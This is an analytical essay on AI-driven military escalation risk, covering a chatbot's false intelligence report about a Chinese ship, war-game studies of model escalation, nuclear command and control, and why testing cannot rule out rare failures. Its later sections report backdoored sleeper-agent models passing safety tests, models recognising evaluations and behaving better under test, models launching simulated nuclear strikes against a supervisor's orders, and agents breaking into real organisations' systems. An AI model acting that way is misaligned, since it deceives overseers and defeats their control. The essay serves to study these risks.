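All of this rests on anonymous sources, and some details come from only two of them. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were airborne. The article attributes the two most dramatic remarks, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", to the same person, while TechRadar attributes them to different people. The Department of Defense and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central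 Command did not immediately answer AFP, the agency behind The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many other outlets that carried the story were retelling CNN's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the chatbot's mistake is hard to judge. A human analyst might also mistake an industrial pump with both civilian and nuclear uses for a weapons component, but mistaking a shipment of furniture for nuclear cargo would be much stranger. It is also not known whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may matter less than it seems.

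Three senators responded to the report by demanding investigations into military and intelligence failures involving AI (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). Two members of the House wrote to the president asking for a briefing and said the episode "could have easily precipitated a war with China" (FedScoop, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Chinese state media responded more mildly than one might expect. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) presented the affair mainly as a reason for the two countries to work together on AI safety.

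An armed boarding in 2026 would have carried a real risk of war, though war was probably not the most likely result. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The case also shows that intelligence services could badly misjudge a Chinese ship's cargo without using a chatbot. But China agreed to the search of the *Yinhe*, which took place in peacetime. An armed boarding in the middle of a regional war would have been much riskier.

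The episode fits Perrow's theory only in part. The error passed from person to person in a fairly simple sequence, and any of them could have caught it by checking the source. Coupling was loose at first and tightened only as the operation approached. Ordinary procedures can fix a sequence of unchecked steps like this, which makes a repeat easier to prevent. But officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single rule for verifying their output, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. One source said that similar hallucinations had occurred before.

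Having several barriers may also provide less protection than expected. Suppose four people review each report, and each misses one false report in ten. If each person checks the raw intelligence and their mistakes are independent, only one false report in 10,000 gets past all four. If the last three read only the first person's polished summary, the share could be close to one in ten.

### Patriot batteries and nuclear false alarms

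Armed forces had trouble with automated warnings long before chatbots. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In March, a battery classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly, and it had no link to the wider network that might have corrected the error. The crew had very little time to decide, and they fired.

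On 2 April, false tracks of an incoming missile appeared on Patriot screens. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, reconstructs what followed in *Army of None* (2018). A commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after his instruments warned him of a hostile radar. He destroyed the battery's radar but hurt nobody.

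The Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, creating millions of possible encounters. The board recognised that, with that many encounters, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that had taught crews to trust the software.

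Scharre contrasts those crews with sailors who operate Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system. The sailors set how much is automated to suit the threat, and they rehearse those settings at length. This supports the Berkeley view that organisation matters, although the Navy learned some of this from a disaster in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

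False alarms of nuclear attack had far more dangerous possible consequences, and in the three best-known cases people had only minutes to recognise them.

| Date | False warning | Cause | Evidence against an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Large Soviet missile attack on the United States | Data from a simulated attack appeared on live displays | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
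| 3 June 1980 | Soviet missiles in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors had detected nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles flying towards the Soviet Union | Sunlight on high clouds, which a satellite registered as launches | Ground radars gave no confirmation, and five missiles seemed too few for a first strike |

In 1979, fighter aircraft took off before staff had resolved the alarm, and in 1980 bomber crews started their engines. The 1983 alarm reached Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, who reported it as false although the computer rated it as highly reliable. His judgment was a barrier that held, but it may not have been the last one, because Soviet leaders would probably also have wanted confirmation from ground radars before launching. Popular accounts that say he saved the world single-handedly may therefore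 overstate his role.

Those checks worked because they relied on separate evidence. Ground radar and satellites that look for engine heat detect missiles by different physical processes, so clouds that cause an error in one are unlikely to cause an error in the other. That advantage can be lost when a chatbot merges satellite data, radar data and intercepts into one paragraph, unless the officer reading it can still see each source separately.

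### From the flash crash to a flash war

In the cases so far, at least one person had time to think, but on 6 May 2010, automated systems in American financial markets reacted to each other so quickly that people had very little time to step in.

According to the joint investigation by the two main US market regulators, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked a broad index of American shares. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other firms' high-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, even though few buyers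 were keeping the contracts.

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered most of their losses. Exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny a share. Some people dispute that the large sale was the main cause. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this form of market manipulation.

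Scharre and others have described a military analogue, a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems would drive each other into serious fighting before people could intervene. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argue that this could happen between rival swarms of armed drones close together in a crisis. A glint of sunlight might look like a rocket launch, leading one swarm to fire in supposed self-defence and the other to return fire. Each side would program its drones to respond fast because waiting might mean losing them. Neither side could test how the two swarms behave together, because each would keep its software secret.

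The argument is sound up to the first exchange of fire. Fast automatic defences already exist, and the F-16 and Patriot case shows that two systems can misread each other even when they belong to the same country. The basic analogy leaves out the risk, raised by the Sarao case, that an enemy will try to deceive the other side's software.

It is much less clear that a clash would grow into a war at machine speed. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times in a few seconds at almost no cost. A drone has to fly to its target, can fire only the weapons it carries, and may be able to attack only once. Reinforcements take hours or days to arrive, and somebody has to send them. Governments can also decide to accept a loss. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. A thirty-second skirmish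 would create a dangerous crisis, but leaders would still have to decide how to respond. The next section covers how the AI systems advising them behave in simulated crises.

In other respects, a failure in war would be harder to stop and reverse than one in the market. No neutral body can halt both armies for five seconds, as an exchange can halt trading, and deaths cannot be cancelled the next day as trades can. The danger would be greatest where physical limits are weakest, as with missiles already in range of their targets or attacks on computer networks. A government that let software launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack would remove most of the delay that might otherwise give people time to intervene.

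### Military cyber agents and civilian infrastructure

Computer networks come closer than drones to the conditions of the flash crash, since an action can cross the world in a fraction of a second and software costs almost nothing to copy. The argument that military cyber agents could cause a catastrophe goes roughly like this:

1. Armed forces will let AI agents attack enemy networks with few human approvals, because approvals are slow.
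2. Some agents will act on systems outside the intended target, by mistake or because they treat them as a route to it.
3. Hospitals, power companies and other civilian services use much of the same software as the target and often connect to the same networks.
4. The operators will sometimes notice too late to prevent the damage.
5. The damage will be catastrophic in itself, or a government will take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

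Armed forces face real pressure to reduce approvals, but there is little public evidence that they have done so. The evidence that agents can stray from their targets is stronger. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. A later section examines these incidents.

Older malicious software shows how closely military and civilian networks are connected. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program, through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread on its own far beyond Ukraine and crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. In 2022, hackers attacked the satellite company Viasat on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and operators lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

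A program can spread widely and still do little damage. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, infected roughly 100,000 computers. It did little harm to most of them because its developers had written it to attack only one arrangement of industrial equipment. An AI agent might be even more selective, since it could work out whether a machine belonged to an army or a hospital. But Stuxnet's developers could inspect the rule that limited its attacks and test that rule in advance, while an agent's restraint would depend partly on trained behaviour that nobody can read in the same way.

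An agent built on a frontier model would also have difficulty spreading like a worm, because the model needs powerful computers and cannot simply copy itself onto an office printer. It would probably have to direct its work from a data centre, where operators who noticed the problem could cut it off. This is a good reason to doubt that such an agent would be impossible to stop. But cutting it off would not undo damage already done, or stop simpler programs it had left behind that could run without it.

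The last step, from serious damage to catastrophe, has the least evidence behind it. NotPetya was extremely expensive but did not start a war. A mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state's electricity grid during a crisis could start one, because the government would have to guess the intention within hours and might suspect the opening of a larger attack. The physical damage depends largely on how easily people can take over from the machines. The German turbines kept producing electricity without their remote connection. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored supply within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A more automated grid, with fewer manual controls and fewer people trained to use them, would take longer to recover.

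## Whether AI advice makes escalation more likely

In the case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot got a fact wrong. Even when its facts are right, AI could worsen a crisis by advising a government to escalate, which means moving to a more serious threat or use of force. This worry usually combines three claims: models tend to recommend escalation, commanders would follow the advice, and faster decisions make a crisis less stable whatever the advice. Each could be true without the others. A model that favors escalation does little harm if commanders ignore its advice, and two governments with excellent advisers could still end up at war if neither took time to think. Nearly all the experiments test only what models recommend.

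### The first war games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary nations and had the same model play all of them in each game. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and a base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each game lasted 14 simulated days. Every day each nation sent messages and chose up to three actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

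The researchers scored every action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for business as usual, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All the models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant fall in score over the whole game. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some games, scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 percent for the base model, which no company would sell as a product.

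Some of these results are hard to interpret because a nation's score rises with both the number of actions it takes and how violent they are. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without taking any violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 even though it sometimes attacked other nations and occasionally used nuclear weapons. Few governments would prefer Llama-2-Chat as an adviser, but GPT-4 scored more than twice as high because it took roughly three times as many actions.

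Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, added the human comparison that Rivera and colleagues lacked. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and ran the same crisis separately with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. On the other actions, the models' choices were sometimes more cautious than the experts' and sometimes less. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon pick targets.

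Two other results are more worrying. The models played much the same whether the researchers described the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when the instructions included the president's priorities of protecting American lives, limiting damage to the fleet and avoiding escalation. Telling a model to avoid escalation may not be enough if the same prompt gives it other goals.

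### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer and harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear-armed rivals, loosely modelled on the Cold War powers, through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew the change was an accident.

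The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
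| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These shares come from only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so one appearance changes a share by about seven percentage points. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the accident rule twice escalated its already extreme choices to all-out war.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, and that other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something to the other side, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats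 and strikes.

Other experiments in 2026 gave very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 76 crises, with different nuclear-armed states in the leading role, and repeated every question five times. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. The combined rate of nuclear threats and use averaged 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real doctrines. The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

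In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate and their leaders expected them to win. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it was already winning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none when the same prompt was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English raised its share to 93 percent.

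All three of these experiments tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the multiple-choice questions, used tactical nuclear weapons in about two-thirds of Payne's games and launched every time in Touchent's English version. Because its behavior varied so much between experiments, an armed force would have to test its own system with its own prompts and data. Newer models do not clearly solve the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it.

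### When each step looks acceptable

Drawing a broader lesson from Payne's games, the Cambridge cosmologist Hiranya Peiris argues in *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (2026) that the safety rules for AI models apply to each action separately and that nothing checks where the actions are leading. Suppose, for example, that two opposing military staffs each approve any response that is at most 20 percent stronger than the enemy's last move. After ten moves, the force in use can grow about sixfold without either side breaking the rule.

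People escalate this way too. A language model also takes the record of earlier moves as input when it chooses the next one, so each hostile exchange can make another seem more reasonable. A model may describe this pattern and still escalate. In one of Payne's games, Claude, playing against itself, described the crisis as an extremely dangerous spiral, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, arguing that rivals everywhere would notice if it backed down.

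A nuclear strike is plainly concerning on its own, so Peiris goes too far in claiming that no single move in the games was. Some of the worst moves were also sudden. In one game, GPT-5.2 went from a conventional operation to a large nuclear campaign in a single turn. Peiris's argument works better for the lower levels of a crisis, where each alert or troop movement can look like a modest reply. Military staff could guard against this gradual escalation by comparing every proposal with both the enemy's last move and the situation at the start of the crisis. Peiris also doubts that monitoring can catch a dangerous course that nobody foresaw. That is a serious problem for agents that write software, but in a nuclear crisis everyone knows which outcome to avoid, and the hard part is agreeing where to stop.

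### From simulated leaders to real ones

A simulated leader has no family in the target city and will not have to govern afterwards. The rules of a game may also reward aggression. All of Payne's games ended with a winner, whereas real governments often settle for a draw. Touchent used a board game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so the results may show how models play games more than how they would advise a president. Multiple-choice questions can leave out the best answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, the models picked it 19 percent of the time. Across all topics, models that picked it usually combined the listed options or added conditions, for example diplomacy backed by pressure.

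High rates of nuclear use by AI models in simulations would be weaker evidence that AI advice makes escalation more likely if people made the same choices, and sometimes they do. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that most Americans they surveyed would approve a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game with senior officials, ended in a nuclear exchange that killed half a billion people, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. But in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of American war games and found that officials were mostly very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

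Researchers would need to have experienced officials and current models play the same crisis to settle whether AI advice makes escalation more likely. Only Lamparth and colleagues have come close, and the models they used are now old. The experiments show that ordinary commercial models can recommend escalation, including nuclear use, under instructions that a military staff might plausibly write, but not that the models recommend it more readily than the staff would.

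### Whether commanders would follow the advice

None of these experiments gave a model's advice to a person who then made the decision, so the evidence is indirect. Lamparth and colleagues told some of their human teams that the AI weapon in the crisis was accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither change measurably affected the teams' recommendations. A study of 48 teams could easily miss a modest effect, but the result raises the concern that experts may rely on a system equally whether or not it is reliable. Petrov, by contrast, rejected a warning that his computer rated as highly reliable.

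Advice can also influence a decision even if no one follows it. Planners usually offer a leader several courses of action, and a nuclear threat that would seem extreme on its own may look moderate on a list that also includes a strike. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal. Because the model's answers vary, an officer who wants a tougher option can also keep asking until the model suggests one. The officer's preference then drives the escalation, though it looks like the result of neutral analysis.

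### Whether speed alone makes a crisis less stable

The argument about speed does not depend on bad advice:

1. AI shortens the time that one side needs to find targets, plan an attack and carry it out.
2. Its rival fears losing its weapons or leaders before it can respond.
3. The rival therefore prepares to act sooner and on weaker evidence.
4. The first side sees these preparations and reasons in the same way.

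In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling called this cycle the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game with human players in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. That was a single game, and it concerned autonomous forces more than advice. The Cuban missile crisis offers some support as well. Many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, and he settled on a naval blockade only after days of discussion.

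Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If software cut the time needed to assess a warning from ten minutes to two, the president would have eight more minutes to think. The danger is that a government might use the saved time to strike earlier, or that an enemy might believe it plans to. Speed probably makes a crisis more stable when it helps a government check a warning, but less stable when it helps destroy the other side's forces.

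### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the network of people, sensors and communications through which leaders learn of an attack, weigh their options and send orders. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that AI for this network is a lower priority at the Department of Defense, although work continues on uses such as protecting it from cyberattack. AI could still enter nuclear command indirectly. Fujimoto and Benz note that the department's 2022 strategy for linking all its forces through a shared command network, with AI to make sense of the data, includes integrating nuclear command.

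An early-warning model that looks for missile launches has to detect an attack, which almost never happens. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and the model never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. If an alarm also required agreement from a second sensor with the same error rate and independent errors, about 99 percent of alarms would be real. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train the model partly on simulated attacks.

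In planning, AI could help match weapons to targets or draft options for a leader. In peacetime, staff have months to find a mistake, so planning is a much safer use of AI than early warning. In a crisis, they may have minutes. The experiments with language models are most relevant to crisis planning, because the model would be suggesting what to do.

Software that defends a network may shut down a link that it wrongly classifies as under attack. Commanders might take the loss of contact as a sign that an attack had begun, as they could have done at Thule in 1968. If the link stayed down, they might also be unable to send an order to hold fire.

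Letting software order a nuclear launch would remove the last human check, so a false warning that a person might have doubted could start a war. The Soviet Union came close to doing this in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker, who would still decide whether to launch.

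Some strategists want more automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that new weapons may leave a president too little time to respond, and that an automated system would convince enemies that a surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. But less human control would make an error harder to stop. Submarines that can survive a first strike also assure a government that it can retaliate, without forcing it to respond immediately.

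### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

An inadvertent nuclear war is one that a government starts because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the risk in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They combined the rate of false alarms, the frequency of crises and the chance that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm. Their 90 percent range was roughly 0.02 to 7 percent a year, or 0.2 to 52 percent over a decade.

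In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the American engineer Martin Hellman made a related estimate for crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He assumed 0.06 dangerous events a year, one in three of which grows into such a crisis. He put the chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use at 10 to 50 percent, and the chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war also at 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying these gives a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance a year that such a crisis leads to full-scale war. The estimate includes deliberate nuclear use, so it is not a direct check on the other figure.

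Neither estimate accounts for AI. If nothing else changed, software that doubled the rate of false alarms would roughly double the Barrett group's estimate, to anywhere from 0.04 to about 14 percent a year. AI advice might also change how leaders behave in a crisis, which is the least certain input in both calculations.

### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2024, China did not join the 60 countries that backed a non-binding text on human control at a summit in Seoul, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Two months later, it publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control.

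Wider agreements have had less success. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a general declaration on military AI in Spain, but the United States and China refused to sign it, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI at APEC* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a UN resolution of December 2025 on human control of nuclear command systems, though the Russian site is a weak source for a vote count. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting at which the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal in 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

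The latest American and Chinese promise on military AI is known only from one official's description. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that superintelligent AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major*, 2026). He did not define a major action. The day before, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin had issued a declaration that promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for them and contained no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

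The pledges deal mainly with who decides to use nuclear weapons. They deal much less with the warning a leader receives, the options presented or the time available to choose. A state could keep its pledge and still give a president two minutes to approve a strike that one model recommended based on another model's warning. The pledges also give other governments no way to check compliance, since satellite images can show missile silos but not the software a command centre runs.

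## Whether testing can rule out a rare failure

Before an armed force fields a warning or targeting system, testers run it on trial cases and count the failures. If they see none, they can calculate how high the failure rate might still be. A clean record is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones.

### The rule of three

As before, n independent trials in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure on each. Testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

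(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, statisticians put the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean run that long less than 5 percent of the time. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in 1,000. To lower it to one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

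The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the trials can't show whether it is. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 97 percent chance of passing 3,000 trials, so it will usually look the same as one that never fails. Medical researchers use the same rule to bound the rate of a drug's side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. That matters for targeting too, because if nobody notices that a recommendation is wrong, it is recorded as a success.

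In the earlier worked example, one use in 100,000 led to a serious failure and one in 100 million to a catastrophe. Testers could put an upper limit of one in 100,000 on the rate of serious failures by running 300,000 trials without one, which is 300 days of use at 1,000 a day. Doing the same for catastrophes at their rate would take 300 million trials, or more than 800 years of use. None of these tests could include the war itself.

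### The limits of testing aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem when airliners began using computers for flight control. American guidance allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this limit would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years. But the limit did not cover software faults, because certifiers had no method they trusted for estimating how often those would occur. Instead, they checked whether developers had followed good practice.

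In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate this sort of reliability. If a flight computer had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers running one copy continuously would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

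Developers normally fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether these repairs could shorten the testing time. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. At that rate, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

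Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the only evidence about a system is one year without a failure, it has a 50 percent chance of a second year without one and a 9 percent chance of ten more. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as long experience with very similar systems. Testers who claim a million failure-free hours after observing only 1,000 must have more or less believed the claim before they started.

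Software that people consult only occasionally is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a computer makes one decision a day and a trial takes a tenth of a second, engineers could expect to test it to the aviation standard in 1.3 years. Decision-support software is more like this case than like an autopilot. But somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. At ten minutes per answer, checking three million targeting recommendations would take 250 analysts a year. The Department of Defense cut its testing staff in 2025.

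### Why war breaks the assumptions

The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and the system stays the same. An armed force can't count on any of these conditions in war.

In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the failure to a software timing error. The battery had run for about 100 hours without a restart, much longer than the Army had expected, and its clock was off by a third of a second. In shorter trials, the error would have been too small to be dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into the rate for another. CNAS expects trained models to encounter unfamiliar situations especially often in war,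 because conflict changes quickly and the enemy is trying to deceive.

An enemy who chooses the inputs can make a very rare failure common. The system from the first section, for example, learned to hunt support trucks instead of missile launchers. If trucks and launchers are apart in one case in 10,000, and the system picks the wrong vehicle in half of those cases, its failure rate is one in 20,000, and 3,000 random trials have an 86 percent chance of missing the problem. The one-in-20,000 rate holds only until an enemy discovers the weakness and exploits it. He can then park the trucks away from the launchers every time, which raises the failure rate to one in two.

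Saboteurs could also plant a flaw during training. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, then harmfully. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the behaviour. Random trials would be very unlikely to include a trigger that only the saboteur knows.

Test trials are not independent, because testers who need millions of cases will probably write a few thousand scenarios and generate variants of each, changing the weather or the number of vehicles. Suppose they run 1,000 variants of each of 3,000 scenarios. If the model always handles every variant of a scenario in the same way, the three million trials count as only 3,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. If results within a scenario have a correlation of just 0.1,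 the usual statistical correction divides the number of trials by about 100, and the bound is about one in 10,000.

Each new version of a model restarts the count of failure-free tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only a long period of operation without failure can show that it hasn't. Suppliers of frontier models release new versions every few months, and a changed instruction or data feed can also alter a model's behaviour. An armed force could freeze one version so that its test results still apply, but it would also keep every known fault and give the enemy longer to study them.

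### When a model recognises the test

Unlike aircraft software, a frontier model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, threatens the assumption that behaviour in trials matches behaviour in use.

The problem became prominent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. According to CNAS, on some alignment tests the model indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often.

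*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models were shown a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would earn 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model always did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

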